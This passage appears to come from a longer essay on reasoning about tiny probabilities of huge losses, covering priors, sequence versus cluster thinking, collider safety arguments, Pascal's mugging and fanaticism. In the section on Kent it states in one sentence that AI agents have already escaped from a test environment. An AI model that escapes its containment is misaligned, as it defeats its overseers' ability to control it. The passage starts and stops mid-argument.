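The formula's answer depends heavily on the prior. If the prior is a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the chance of a value above 10 is about one in 10²³, so someone who starts with it has practically ruled out an exceptional action before looking at any evidence.

In the comments on Karnofsky's essay, Toby Ord agrees that people should adjust their estimates. For example, we should expect someone who scores 150 on one IQ test to score lower on the next. But he thinks a normal distribution is the wrong prior for Pascal's mugging, and that even ordinary health programmes don't quite fit a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. Another commenter, David Barry, applies different priors to a deworming programme with an estimated cost of $100 per life saved, which he assumes is near the best such charities can do. He would expect a typical charity to spend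 about $4,500 per life saved if charities' cost-effectiveness varies by a factor of 10,000, but $260 if it varies only by a factor of ten.

Some priors have *heavy tails*, meaning extreme values are rare but much more common than under a bell curve. *Limiting the Shrinkage for the Exceptional by Objective Robust Bayesian Analysis* (2025) compares a normal prior with a heavy-tailed Cauchy prior whose middle half covers the same range. The normal prior is "myopic to the exception" because it pulls estimates back more the further they are from the average. The Cauchy prior pulls back moderately surprising estimates but barely changes extreme ones. *Horseshoe-Type Shrinkage from Ratio-Generated Priors* (2026) proves more generally that, for a family of heavy-tailed priors, the correction shrinks towards zero as the estimate grows, provided the size of the error stays the same.

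If we put Karnofsky's numbers into both priors, they disagree most about large estimates that are fairly precise.

| Estimate | Standard deviation of the error | Adjusted value, normal prior | Adjusted value, Cauchy prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 5 | 9.8 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.6 |

The Cauchy prior also shrinks the wild claims in the last two rows to a tiny fraction of their original size. But a claim of 1,000 now has the same adjusted value as a claim of 10, so making a claim more extravagant no longer lowers its adjusted value. If the prior had even heavier tails, the adjusted value would grow with the claim, and Karnofsky's answer to the mugger would fail.

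Gagnon (2021), in *Robustness against conflicting prior information in regression*, wants heavy-tailed priors to give similar results to ordinary ones unless the prior and the data conflict. That similarity makes it hard for someone who has only dealt with ordinary cases to tell which kind of prior fits the world.

The wrong prior could hide a real emergency. For example, the worst flood of each decade in a town might average 2 metres, with a standard deviation of 0.5 metres. A geologist warns that a slope above the reservoir is about to collapse and would send a 10-metre wave through the town. Her estimate has a standard deviation of 2 metres. If the town council combines it with a normal prior based on past floods, the adjusted height is 2.5 metres, so the council builds a 3-metre wall. Even if she halved her error, the adjusted height would rise only to 3.6 metres. The council's arithmetic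 is correct, but a landslide wave isn't the usual kind of flood, and past floods are very weak evidence of how high it would be.

Karnofsky and Amodei have both changed their minds about some large risks. In 2014 Karnofsky admitted that he had at first resisted the views of people who worried about global catastrophes because he took their arguments for naive chains of logic. He later decided that they had done more research than he thought. Amodei wrote in the 2011 comments that the existential risks he took seriously were mainly asteroid impacts and nuclear war. He thought most of the extreme technologies people worried about were poorly understood and relatively far off, and he did not expect ever to have to choose in practice between giving to reduce existential risk and giving to relieve poverty. His change of mind doesn't prove that he was wrong in 2011, since there was much less evidence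 about AI then. But a sceptical prior is only safe if people keep looking for evidence that could overcome it.

### One long argument or many short ones

In GiveWell's *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014), Karnofsky describes two ways to make a decision. Someone using *sequence thinking* builds a single chain of reasoning, makes her best guess at each step, and accepts the conclusion. Someone using *cluster thinking* looks at the decision from several angles and limits the weight of any that are very uncertain.

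He compares a charity that vaccinates children with one that does research towards space colonisation. A sequence thinker might halve her estimate for the vaccine charity twice to allow for mistakes, and cut her estimate for the space charity by 95%, 75%, 80% and 95% in turn, which leaves 1/8,000 of it. The space charity still comes out ahead if its original estimate was more than 2,000 times the vaccine charity's. A cluster thinker would count the space estimate as one point in that charity's favour and weigh it against the vaccine charity's better organisation, its support from experts, and the good record of similar charities.

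When an estimate depends on a long chain of steps, overlooking or misjudging one of them can make the result badly wrong. Karnofsky mentions an argument by the economist Robin Hanson for having one's body frozen after death, which requires ten things to go right. Hanson gives each a probability between 50% and 80%. If the true probability of one of them is one in 100,000, the combined probability is too high by a factor of tens of thousands, even if the other nine estimates are right. Karnofsky adds that when one part of a forecasting system gives an answer 10 billion times larger than the others, the likely explanation is a coding error.

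The earlier formula supports part of this. An estimate of 10 with an error of 3 has an adjusted value of 1. If nine analysts reach the same estimate by unrelated methods, the error of their average is only 1, and the adjusted value rises to 5. Averaging doesn't remove the error from a mistaken assumption they all share, so nine people who have read the same book about AI risk may add little to the evidence in the book.

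Cluster thinking can lead a person to ignore an enormous difference that is real, because it gives an uncertain argument that something is 100,000 times as important no more weight than an equally uncertain argument that it is ten times as important. Karnofsky admits that the results can look strange. He also thinks sequence thinking is better for finding new ideas and for letting other people see where an argument goes wrong, and that the world needs more of it. He prefers to investigate with sequence thinking and make the final choice with cluster thinking. For a doubtful risk with enormous stakes, this means following the argument as far as it goes before deciding how much money to spend on it.

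### When the reassuring number is wrong

So far the danger has been that a frightening estimate is too high. A reassuring estimate can be wrong too, as the earlier discussion of the atmospheric ignition calculation suggested. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give the general argument. When experts calculate that a catastrophe has a one-in-a-billion chance of happening, they have really calculated its probability on the assumption that their argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is:

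P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

The first term is the experts' figure multiplied by the chance that they are right. The second is the chance of a catastrophe if their argument is flawed, multiplied by the chance that it is flawed.

Suppose there is a one-in-1,000 chance that the argument is seriously flawed, and that if it is, the chance of catastrophe is one in 1,000. The possibility of a flaw then adds one in a million to the probability of catastrophe, making the total about 1,000 times the published figure.

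One in 1,000 is a fair guess. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Hospital staff get about 1–2% of drug doses wrong, even though a patient's life may depend on the calculation. Tim Nieman, a consultant, noticed an error in the simulation in Smith and Winkler's paper on the optimizer's curse, and some of the paper's estimates of the curse turned out to be less than half the correct size.

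An argument can fail because the calculation contains a mistake, the model leaves something out, or the underlying theory is wrong. In the 19th century, Lord Kelvin used the Earth's heat to calculate that the planet was between 20 and 40 million years old. He didn't know about radioactivity, which also heats the Earth, and rechecking his calculation would not have revealed it.

Doubts about an argument can raise or lower the estimated chance of a catastrophe. If experts put the chance at 99.9%, the possibility of a mistake should lower it. But doubts about an extremely low estimate, such as one in a billion, nearly always raise it, because almost any other number is higher.

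Like Karnofsky's adjustment, this one implies that an unreliable calculation should leave a person near what she would have believed without it. Both adjustments therefore lower wildly frightening estimates and raise wildly reassuring ones.

Karnofsky still disliked the paper's argument that even if there is a 90% chance that Ord and colleagues' method is wrong, a one-in-a-billion estimate should rise to about one in 10 million. He thought this was like keeping 0.01% of an extravagant claim and calling it cautious. Ord replied that the reasoning is consistent with Bayesian probability and only uses a different prior. They disagree about how likely the catastrophe was before anyone did the calculation, which neither formula can determine.

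### Could a particle collider destroy the Earth?

Physicists have twice had to answer this question in public. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened at Brookhaven in the United States, some people feared that it might produce "strangelets", hypothetical lumps of matter that could convert the whole planet into the same kind of matter. An influential analysis put the chance below two in a billion for each year of operation. It relied on the fact that particles from space constantly collide at even higher energies without destroying the stars.

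The analysis had about 30 steps. If each had only a one-in-10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, more than a million times larger than the risk it was estimating.

In 2005, after the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that the safety argument was flawed because our own survival is poor evidence of safety. Even if such collisions often destroyed planets, anyone left to discuss the question would be on a planet that had survived. They corrected for this and put the risk below one in a trillion a year.

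The Large Hadron Collider (LHC) near Geneva raised a different fear, that it would create a black hole. Its safety analysis used three arguments, each designed to hold if the previous one failed. Physicists expect tiny black holes to evaporate at once. If they didn't, they should keep their electric charge, and particles from space would long ago have made black holes that stopped inside the Earth, yet the Earth has survived. If they neither evaporated nor kept their charge, they would either take longer to consume the Earth than it would last anyway, or already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

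Ord and colleagues praise this use of three arguments. If each had an independent one-in-100 chance of failing, the chance that all three fail would be one in a million. The real chance is probably higher, because the arguments share some physics and the same people made them.

They still thought the report was not enough. Suppose society would accept an expected loss of 1,000 lives in exchange for what the LHC might discover. With 6.5 billion people alive at the time, the probability of disaster would have to be below about one in 6.5 million. If there is a one-in-10,000 chance that the safety case is flawed, the probability of disaster given a flaw would have to be below about 0.15%. They could find no good argument that it was that low.

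The weak point in Ord and colleagues' case is their estimate of the chance of disaster if the safety argument is flawed, because it is a guess that ignores the best evidence we have. A flawed safety argument doesn't make an experiment dangerous. At Brookhaven, the corrected risk estimate was lower than the original. But physicists can't prove that the chance is small by repeating the argument in doubt, so Ord and colleagues wanted further checks and independent reviews.

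Calculating an even smaller probability doesn't help much, because the reasoning behind the calculation could be wrong. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Michelangelo Mangano, who co-wrote the LHC's black-hole analysis, once spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. Even a one-in-a-billion chance of an error in the reasoning is 10³¹ times larger than 10⁻⁴⁰.

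Taken too far, this argument could rule out every action, since nobody can prove that even dropping a pencil won't end the world. Ord and colleagues answer that there is no plausible way for dropping a pencil to do this, so *not* dropping it seems just as likely to be disastrous and the two risks cancel. A collider is different because physicists could describe how it might cause a disaster.

### Many risks could claim first place

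The physicist Adrian Kent criticised the early assessments of strangelet risk. In *Fundamental Physics, Existential Risks and Human Futures* (2026), he recalls that colleagues resisted the basic point that a risk's size matters as well as its probability. One safety argument concluded that the chance of accidentally destroying the Earth was at most two in 100,000, which allows for an expected loss of about 100,000 lives. He puts the figure at very roughly 10 trillion if future generations are included.

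Kent now has a speculative concern of his own. He suspects that physicists will find something beyond quantum theory, and that it might make computers far more powerful. He fears that if AI systems find it first, humans may have little say in what follows. He therefore wants people to look for it while they can still direct physics research, which is perhaps for another 30 years. Unusually, he says how likely he thinks each hypothesis is.

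| Hypothesis | Kent's credence |
|---|---|
| Gravity does not follow quantum theory | 25% |
| New physics allows measurements that quantum theory forbids | 10% |
| Those measurements make computers much more powerful in the medium term | 1% |
| New laws of physics connected with consciousness | 20% |
| Those laws make computers much more powerful in the medium term | 1% |

Kent has even bet on measurements beyond quantum theory. If physicists find them by 2040, his colleague Renato Renner owes him 100 cases of wine. Otherwise, Kent owes Renner one. Kent's side of the bet is worth taking for anyone who puts the chance above about 1%.

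Kent points out that even if his credences are 1,000 times too high, multiplying them by the possible impact still gives very large values. If losing control of such a discovery would kill everyone, a credence of one in 100,000 gives an expected loss of 80,000 lives. On this reasoning, both computing hypotheses could be called the most important problem in the world, and so could strangelets and black holes.

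The optimizer's curse gets worse as the list of candidate risks grows, and it is easy to think of more. If somebody compared 1,000 equally important risks, using estimates that were typically off by a factor of ten, the top-ranked one would usually look about 1,700 times as important as it is. People who look for the most important possible risk may therefore find the one with the most exaggerated estimate.

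Kent recognises the problem. He says that before we let a large expected loss sway us, we need a "horizon scan" of other hypotheses that might score as high. He also lists questions that could undermine his own proposal, including whether a better future is much more likely if humans make the discovery. That question is the closest he comes to d, but his table gives no credence for it. For now he is asking for research into these questions, and his estimates support that much better than they would support an expensive attempt to prevent the danger.

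Someone who prioritises AI catastrophe because of its stakes needs to make the same comparison. AI fares better in that comparison than post-quantum computing, because more than a thousand researchers have estimated the risk and AI agents have already escaped from a test environment.

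## Tiny probabilities of enormous losses

The rule that a precaution is worth taking when d × L is greater than C sets no lower limit on d, so a large enough loss justifies a precaution however little it reduces the risk. Karnofsky's adjustment prevents this only for people whose prior practically rules out enormous values. Everyone else has to decide what to do when the probability is almost zero and the loss has no limit, and philosophers have argued about that since the seventeenth century.

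### Pascal's wager

The mathematician Blaise Pascal argued that a person who doubts God's existence should still live as a believer, because a believer might gain eternal happiness and would lose very little if there were no God. His argument uses the first two columns of outcomes in this table.

| | God exists | There is no god | A god exists who rewards only atheists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believe | Infinite reward | A few pleasures lost | No reward |
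| Don't believe | No reward | Nothing lost | Infinite reward |

An infinite reward multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinite. In the first two columns, therefore, the expected value of believing is infinite and that of not believing is finite. This holds whether the person's credence in God is one half or one in a trillion.

The third column shows the usual objection to the wager. In *Pascal's Mugging*, Yudkowsky (2007) thinks the wager is easy to answer because there are so many possible gods, including a "Professor God" who admits only atheists to heaven. With that god in the table, both choices have infinite expected value, so the calculation no longer favours either.

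This answer assumes that all infinite expected values are equal. But a ticket to heaven that works only if a coin lands heads is clearly worse than one that always works, although both have infinite expected value. Beckstead and Thomas (2023) reject the assumption for a similar reason in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*. If a higher chance of heaven is better, the gods cancel out only when they are exactly equally probable. Someone who finds one religion's God slightly more believable than Professor God still has a reason to believe in that God.

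### Pascal's mugging

Yudkowsky wanted a version of the problem without infinities and named it Pascal's mugging. Bostrom (2009) retells it as a dialogue in *Pascal's mugging*.

A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to bring back ten times its contents tomorrow. Pascal refuses. He admits there might be a one in 1,000 chance that the mugger will keep his word, so the mugger raises the offer to 2,000 times the contents. Pascal finds this much harder to believe, because the wallet holds 10 livres and he doubts that the mugger has 20,000.

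The mugger then claims to have magic powers and offers Pascal 1,000 quadrillion (10¹⁸) extra happy days for the money in his wallet, which is worth one happy day to him. Pascal puts the probability that the mugger has these powers and will use them as promised at one in 10 quadrillion (10⁻¹⁶). The expected return is 10¹⁸ × 10⁻¹⁶ = 100 happy days, a net gain of 99 after subtracting the day he gives up. Pascal can find no mistake in the arithmetic and hands over the wallet.

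Pascal's earlier reply was good, since a bigger promise is less believable. But it protects him only if his credence falls as fast as the promise grows. Suppose the mugger keeps multiplying his promise by 1,000, and Pascal finds each new promise ten times less credible than the last.

| Extra happy days promised | Pascal's credence | Expected happy days |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ | 10⁻¹⁶ | 1 |
| 10¹⁹ | 10⁻¹⁷ | 100 |
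| 10²² | 10⁻¹⁸ | 10,000 |
| 10²⁵ | 10⁻¹⁹ | 1,000,000 |

In Yudkowsky's version, a stranger demands five dollars and threatens to use powers from outside our universe to kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people if he is refused. The number is so large that it is hard to assign the threat a probability low enough to offset it. Each extra arrow repeats the previous operation. 3↑3 is 3³, or 27, and 3↑↑3 is 3²⁷, or about 7.6 trillion. 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of powers of three that is 7.6 trillion levels high, and 3↑↑↑↑3 is vastly larger still.

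A number like 3↑↑↑↑3 is very easy to describe. In the standard mathematical version of Occam's razor, a hypothesis becomes half as probable with each extra bit of information needed to state it. If adding another arrow takes ten bits, the threat becomes about 1,000 times less probable, but the number of victims grows by a vastly larger factor. Yudkowsky imagines a fraction written as a decimal point, as many zeros as the Bible has letters, and then a 1. Multiplying 3↑↑↑↑3 by that fraction hardly changes it.

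Some readers objected that refusing to pay might just as easily save those people. That objection works only if the two possibilities cancel exactly, and one reader pointed out that people keep their word slightly more often than chance. Another warned that anyone who pays will soon meet more muggers. That is a good practical reason to refuse, but the losses to them are finite and small compared with 3↑↑↑↑3 lives.

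Yudkowsky would not pay either. He would sooner question his own understanding of rationality, but in 2007 he could not say what was wrong with the calculation. *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (Russell 2022) is a sequel to Bostrom's dialogue. In it, a friend advises Pascal to allow for mistakes about his own expected utilities, and the two work out how far this would help him avoid being mugged again.

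### The devil's deals

In decision theory, *fanaticism* is the view that a chance of a large enough good, however small the chance, is better than any given certain good. Expected value theory implies fanaticism if value has no upper limit, because a gamble with probability ε of winning beats a certain good worth v whenever the prize is worth more than v / ε.

*In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2022) describes a donor who can spend $2,000 either on saving one person from malaria or on research into running minds on positronium, a form of matter that will be common in the far future. If the research donation has a one in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of leading to infinitely many happy lives, a fanatic would fund the research, even if the same money could save a billion people from malaria.

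Few philosophers defend letting tiny probabilities of enormous stakes decide what to do, but Beckstead and Thomas show how hard this is to avoid. A dying woman has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that has a 0.999 probability of giving her ten years, and she accepts. He then offers 100 years with probability 0.999², and keeps making offers, each time multiplying the years by ten and cutting the probability by 0.1%.

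| Swaps made | Years of happy life | Probability that the ticket works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.999 |
| 693 | 10⁶⁹³ | 0.5 |
| 2,994 | 10²⁹⁹⁴ | 0.05 |
| 13,809 | 10¹³⁸⁰⁹ | One in a million |
| 46,029 | 10⁴⁶⁰²⁹ | 10⁻²⁰ |
| 50,000 | 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ | 2 × 10⁻²² |

Each swap seems worth making, but after 50,000 of them she is practically certain to die that night. If each ticket is better than the one before, and "better than" is transitive, then the last ticket is better than the first. She has to accept that conclusion or give up one of the two assumptions.

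She could deny that "better than" is transitive, and hold that each ticket is better than the one before it but the final ticket is not better than the first. If she also prefers the first ticket to the final one, her preferences run in a circle, and the devil can charge her a small fee for each swap, sell her the first ticket back, and start again. Beckstead and Thomas are not inclined to accept this option, though they think it reasonable to find it somewhat more attractive after seeing the problems with the others.

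She could refuse one of the swaps, which Beckstead and Thomas call timidity. She must then turn down a ticket because of a tiny drop in probability, even if the devil offers a billion times as many years.

They think this is worse than it sounds, and use a raffle to explain why. A machine will save 1,000 lives if a ticket with a 10% chance of winning is drawn. An engineer offers to make it save 10,000 instead, but with a 1% chance of a fault that would reduce the number to 999. This is obviously an improvement. She repeats the offer, each time multiplying the usual number by ten and saving one fewer life if the fault occurs. After 1,000 of these changes, the machine has a 9.9% chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰³ lives, but saves nobody if the fault occurs. A timid theory may have to say that this machine is no better than the original, which would mean that at least one of the changes did not improve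 it.

Or she could take every swap and be a fanatic. (Beckstead and Thomas call nearly the same view recklessness.)

### What fanaticism costs

The obvious drawback is that the woman dies tonight for the sake of a ticket that almost certainly doesn't work, but there are less obvious drawbacks too.

In the *St Petersburg gamble*, someone tosses a coin until it lands heads. The prize is 2 units of value if that takes one toss, 4 if it takes two, 8 if it takes three, and so on. Each possibility adds 1 to the expected value, so the total is infinite and the gamble is better than any prize it could give. Suppose two people each hold such a gamble and one of them plays. Whatever she wins, she should want to swap it for the other person's unplayed gamble, even though the two gambles were equally good before she played. Beckstead and Thomas prove that every fanatic can face a gamble like this, even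 one who doesn't use expected values. A fanatic can avoid the problem only by giving up the more basic principle that an option is at least as good as another if its result is never worse.

Fanaticism also brings back the infinities that Yudkowsky had removed. A fanatic prefers a tiny chance of some very long life to 100 years for certain. Eternal life is better than a very long one, so she must also prefer the same tiny chance of eternal life to the 100 years. Beckstead and Thomas imagine that our descendants are almost sure that nobody can ever create infinite value. If these descendants are fanatics, they will devote nearly all their resources to looking for a way to create it, instead of building the best society they can, and will continue for as long as they think it might be possible. Even when a fanatic behaves normally, her reasons are strange. She might avoid smoking mainly to live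 long enough for someone to discover how to give her infinite value, and avoiding lung cancer would be a minor consideration.

### Wilkinson's defence

Wilkinson grants that fanaticism seems absurd, but he doubts that our intuitions about small probabilities are reliable. In one experiment, many people thought an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm was no worse than one with no risk at all. In another, people would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss. A 1% chance is far from negligible, so people who treat it as zero are unlikely to judge a one-in-a-billion chance well.

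Wilkinson also argues that rejecting fanaticism has absurd consequences of its own. He assumes that each life saved is worth the same, however many others are saved. A critic of fanaticism might say that a one-in-a-billion chance of saving lives, however many, is never better than saving 1,000 people for certain. Wilkinson asks whether that chance could be better than saving one person for certain.

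If she says yes, her ranking depends on scale. She prefers, say, a one-in-a-billion chance of saving 10³⁰ people to saving one person. But when both numbers of people are multiplied by 1,000, she no longer prefers the gamble, which is now a one-in-a-billion chance of saving 10³³ people, to saving 1,000 people, even though the probabilities and proportions are the same.

If she says no, and would say the same for any certain good, however small, then there must be two probabilities between one in a billion and certainty, as close together as anyone likes, such that no benefit at the lower one is better than even a trivial benefit at the higher one. By her ranking, curing a headache with the higher probability would be at least as good as saving 10³⁰ people with the lower.

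Scale dependence is much the easier of the two to accept. Anyone who thinks value has a limit already believes that scale matters, so she will not see Wilkinson's point as an objection. Wilkinson himself admits that refusing one of the devil's swaps might seem a small drawback if it avoids fanaticism.

### Four ways to refuse the mugger

#### A limit on value

Economists often use a number called *utility* to represent how much an outcome counts in a decision, and some insist that utility has an upper limit. If no number of extra days can be worth more to Pascal than a million ordinary happy days, the mugger's best possible offer is worth 10⁶ × 10⁻¹⁶ = 10⁻¹⁰ days, and Pascal keeps his wallet. Similarly, if no loss can count for more than M, a precaution is never worth taking when d is less than C / M.

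The limit also gives odd results for gambles with ordinary probabilities. Beckstead and Thomas compare two bets on a fair coin. The first gives 10¹⁰ years of happy life on heads and an hour of misery on tails. The second gives 10⁸⁰ years of happy life on heads and an hour and one second of misery on tails. If the value of 10¹⁰ happy years is already very close to the limit, the first bet is better, because the extra second of misery outweighs all the additional years.

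With losses, the limit has to apply to how bad things can get, which Beckstead and Thomas find even harder to believe. Suppose that 10¹² deaths are already 99% as bad as anything could be. A coin toss between no deaths and 10²⁰ deaths is then about half as bad as anything could be, so it is better than 10¹² deaths for certain. A rule meant to stop people from chasing improbable prizes therefore requires them to accept a 50% risk of a hundred million times as many deaths.

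How close the world already is to the limit also matters, and that may depend on events nobody here can affect. If enough good things happened in remote galaxies long ago, greatly improving the lives of hundreds of millions of very poor people today would have only trivial value. This seems to me the hardest consequence to accept, because the poor people and the help they receive would be the same either way.

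Someone who believes in the limit may not be able to rely on it anyway. Suppose she also gives some small credence to a theory on which value has no limit. Many philosophers think she should treat doubts about ethics like any other uncertainty and combine the theories by expected utility. Under some plausible assumptions, her overall utility is then a weighted sum:

u = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂

Here u₁ has a limit but u₂ does not. Both weights are positive, so u has no limit either, and she is a fanatic. She could avoid this by following only the theory she thinks most probable, but then she would be ignoring a theory she thinks is 49% likely to be true.

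#### Ignoring small probabilities

In 1714 the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested treating very improbable outcomes as impossible. The philosopher Bradley Monton has revived the idea. According to Wilkinson, Monton argues that maximising expected value works well over a long enough run of decisions, but a person lives only once and will never make enough of them for a one-in-a-quadrillion bet to succeed. *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* similarly suggests that such probabilities violate an unstated assumption of expected utility theory, but acknowledges that any cutoff is still a little arbitrary.

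Wilkinson replies that Monton's argument works better for selfish choices than for moral ones. How well the world goes depends on a vast number of decisions by different people, and some very improbable bets among them may succeed.

The rule also needs careful wording, because any outcome is improbable if described in enough detail. An even chance of ten happy years includes countless ways those years could go, each with a probability below the threshold. Beckstead and Thomas therefore suggest ignoring extreme outcomes instead of improbable ones. The decision-maker sorts the outcomes from worst to best and ignores a small share of the probability at each end, except to break ties.

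This version still has a sharp cutoff. If the slice is one in a billion, a chance just below one in a billion of creating 10⁸⁰ lives is no better than a chance just above it of creating one life. It also permits long shots that seem almost as foolish as the ones it forbids, since a bet just above the threshold can still justify giving up any certain good if the prize is big enough.

Small probabilities also add up when a risk is repeated. Gregory Lewis, who works on existential risk, roughly estimates that crossing a British road without looking carries an eight-in-a-million chance of injury. Someone who ignored every risk below one in 100,000 would never look. If she crossed one road a day for 70 years, her chance of being injured at least once would be about 18%.

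Philosophers who favour a threshold must also say what it applies to. Suppose a catastrophe has a 5% chance of happening and a donation reduces that chance by one in a trillion. If the threshold applies to the donor's chance of making a difference, she should ignore the catastrophe, and so should everyone else who could give a similar amount, even if together they could prevent it. In Beckstead and Thomas's version, the threshold applies to the outcome. A 5% catastrophe is far too probable to fall within the slice of outcomes that is ignored, so each tiny reduction counts in full. According to a summary of her *Tiny Probabilities and the Value of the Far Future*, Petra Kosonen argues that discounting small probabilities protects people from Pascal's mugging but does not give them good reason to disregard the far future.

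#### Hanson's penalty

Two days after Yudkowsky posted his puzzle, the economist Robin Hanson suggested in a comment that it could be answered by lowering credence as the number of people affected rises. Wikipedia's *Pascal's mugging* quotes the comment. If one person can decide the fate of N others, then only about one person in N can be in that position. Anyone who seems to be in it should therefore start with a credence of around 1/N that they really are. Multiplying that credence by N gives about 1, however many victims the mugger adds.

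This answer is attractive because it gives a reason for the lower credence that doesn't depend on wanting to refuse the mugger. It applies less directly to Bostrom's version, in which the mugger promises extra days to Pascal alone.

Yudkowsky objected in *Pascal's Muggle* (2013) that the penalty could make a person ignore excellent evidence. Suppose the mugger tears open the sky to demonstrate his powers. Human senses can fail, so no experience can provide unlimited evidence, but suppose this sight is 10³⁰ times more likely if the mugger is telling the truth. That would easily overcome the penalty for a threat to eight billion people, yet it would make no noticeable difference to a starting credence of one in 3↑↑↑↑3. The person would have to decide in advance that nothing they could ever see would convince them.

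This objection is serious for numbers like 3↑↑↑↑3. It is much weaker for catastrophes that would kill everyone alive, because good evidence can overcome odds of one in eight billion. For example, astronomers who measured an asteroid's orbit carefully enough could conclude that the Earth was in danger and that they were the people able to save it.

In 2007, Yudkowsky had already considered a different penalty, on hypotheses that would take a lot of computing to simulate. He worried that the penalty would also require us to doubt that other galaxies exist, because tiny lights on a painted backdrop would take less computing to simulate.

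#### Uncertainty about everything else

The philosopher Christian Tarsney rejects expected value theory and relies on a much weaker principle called *stochastic dominance*. It holds that one option is better than another if it has at least as high a chance of reaching any given level of value, and a higher chance of reaching at least one level. On its own, this principle doesn't determine whether Pascal should pay, because keeping the wallet gives him a better chance of a small good, while paying gives him a better chance of an enormous one.

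The principle becomes more demanding when a person considers the total value of the universe, most of which she knows little about. Suppose she can either save 1,000 lives for certain or take a one-in-a-million chance of saving a vast number. Her uncertainty about the value of everything else follows a Cauchy distribution, the heavy-tailed curve from the previous section, with a 50% chance that the value lies within a billion lives of the midpoint.

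Saving 1,000 lives brings the total up to that midpoint only if it would otherwise have fallen short by 1,000 or less, which has a chance of about 3.2 in ten million. The gamble brings the total up to the midpoint if it succeeds and the total would otherwise have been below the midpoint, which has a chance of 5 in ten million. If its prize is large enough, the gamble also gives her a better chance of reaching any other level, so she has to take it.

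Wilkinson explains that stochastic dominance requires the gamble whenever the spread of the background uncertainty is at least v / ε, where v is the certain benefit and ε is the probability that the gamble succeeds. With less uncertainty, she may be free to refuse it. Tarsney can therefore derive a cutoff instead of choosing one by hand. He argues that we are uncertain enough about the number of inhabited planets that stochastic dominance requires many gambles with probabilities down to one in a billion, and probably well below that. The distribution of her uncertainty must also have heavy tails. If it were normal, the gamble would not dominate, however wide the distribution was.

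In Wilkinson's objection, all of someone's background uncertainty is about what happened in the ancient Indus Valley civilisation more than 3,000 years ago, and this uncertainty obliges her to take the gamble. She could spend years on research and find out exactly what happened. She knows that whatever she discovered, the uncertainty would be gone and she would be free to refuse, yet she isn't allowed to refuse now. Wilkinson thinks this is more absurd than fanaticism, and that anyone who rejects fanaticism but accepts stochastic dominance faces either this problem or a worse one.

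It is certainly peculiar. But the fanatic, who is consistent before and after the research, would take the gamble at 10⁻¹⁰⁰ as well.

### Where "tiny" begins

The EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging* says that people sometimes misapply the term to any case with high stakes, although a mugging also needs a very small probability. A probability of 1% or one in 1,000 may not be small enough.

Lewis argues that one in a million isn't small enough to ignore either, because people routinely guard against risks of that size and nobody thinks them foolish. A jet engine fails about once in 400,000 hours of flight, and fewer than one flight in a million ends in a fatal crash because of engine failure. Pilots still practise for it in simulators and hold a briefing on it before every take-off. Skipping one briefing would almost certainly do no harm, so each briefing reduces the risk by far less than one in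 a million. Astronomers look for asteroids although the chance of a planet-killing collision is between about one in a million and one in ten million per century.

Aviation may seem a poor comparison, because small reductions in risk across millions of flights a year almost certainly save lives. Monton could accept that and still ignore a one-in-a-million chance that comes only once. The asteroid example is harder for him, since a collision large enough to end civilisation could happen only once.

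Lewis doesn't claim that the same reasoning works at a probability of 10⁻⁶⁰. He accepts that some of these precautions may be excessive, but thinks this would be because their drawbacks outweigh their benefits, not because the probabilities are too small to matter.

How well a probability is supported may matter more than its size. In an election, the chance of casting the deciding vote shrinks as the electorate grows, but the number of people who benefit from a better government grows with it. A vote can therefore be as worthwhile in a country of 300 million as in one of three million. If astronomers could calculate from orbital data that a telescope would reduce the risk of extinction by one in a trillion, it would be reasonable to use that number. Pascal has no such basis for his 10⁻¹⁶, and he could as easily have said 10⁻³⁰. The mugger's offer would then have been worth a trillionth of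 a day.

### Credences of 5%, one in a million and 10⁻²⁰

Suppose a charity can either save 1,000 lives for certain or use the same money to reduce some risk by a tenth. The risk reduction d is then p / 10, and the precaution has the higher expected value if L exceeds 1,000 / d lives. The table shows how large L has to be at three credences, and what the other views would change.

| View | Credence of 5% | One in a million | 10⁻²⁰ |
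|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value with no limit | Act if L is above 200,000 lives | Act if L is above 10 billion | Act if L is above 10²⁴ |
| No loss counts for more than 10¹² lives | Much the same | Much the same | Never act |
| Ignore risks below one in a billion | The same | The same | Never act |
| Hanson's penalty | The same | The same, but a claim of more victims lowers the credence | Act only if there is strong evidence as well as a large claim |
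| Stochastic dominance | Must act if L is large enough | Probably must act if L is large enough | May refuse unless background uncertainty spans about 10²⁴ lives |

These disputes hardly matter when the probability is 5%, because a risk that likely is serious on every view. A person who doubts that the danger is real can still put it first without being a fanatic.

At a probability of one in a million, the risk still counts under every view, but it no longer automatically comes first. If L is the eight billion people now alive, the precaution saves 800 lives in expectation, so the charity should save the 1,000 instead. If L includes Bostrom's 10¹⁶ future lives, the precaution saves a billion lives in expectation. The result depends on whether those future people count and how likely they are to exist, rather than on any special feature of small probabilities.

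At a probability of 10⁻²⁰, ordinary arithmetic is usually enough to dismiss the claim. The precaution's expected saving is less than a hundred-billionth of a life if L is everyone alive, and one hundred-thousandth of a life if L is 10¹⁶. The precaution is worth taking only if L is something like Bostrom's estimate of about 10⁵² lives for a future full of minds that run on computers, which makes the expected saving 10³¹ lives. It matters who is right about fanaticism only in that case. A fanatic who accepts that figure should take the precaution, unless a horizon scan like Kent's finds other dangers with equally strong claims. She would then need some reason to think one of them more probable than the rest, as with Pascal's rival gods.

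## Whether work on AI risk is a case of Pascal's mugging

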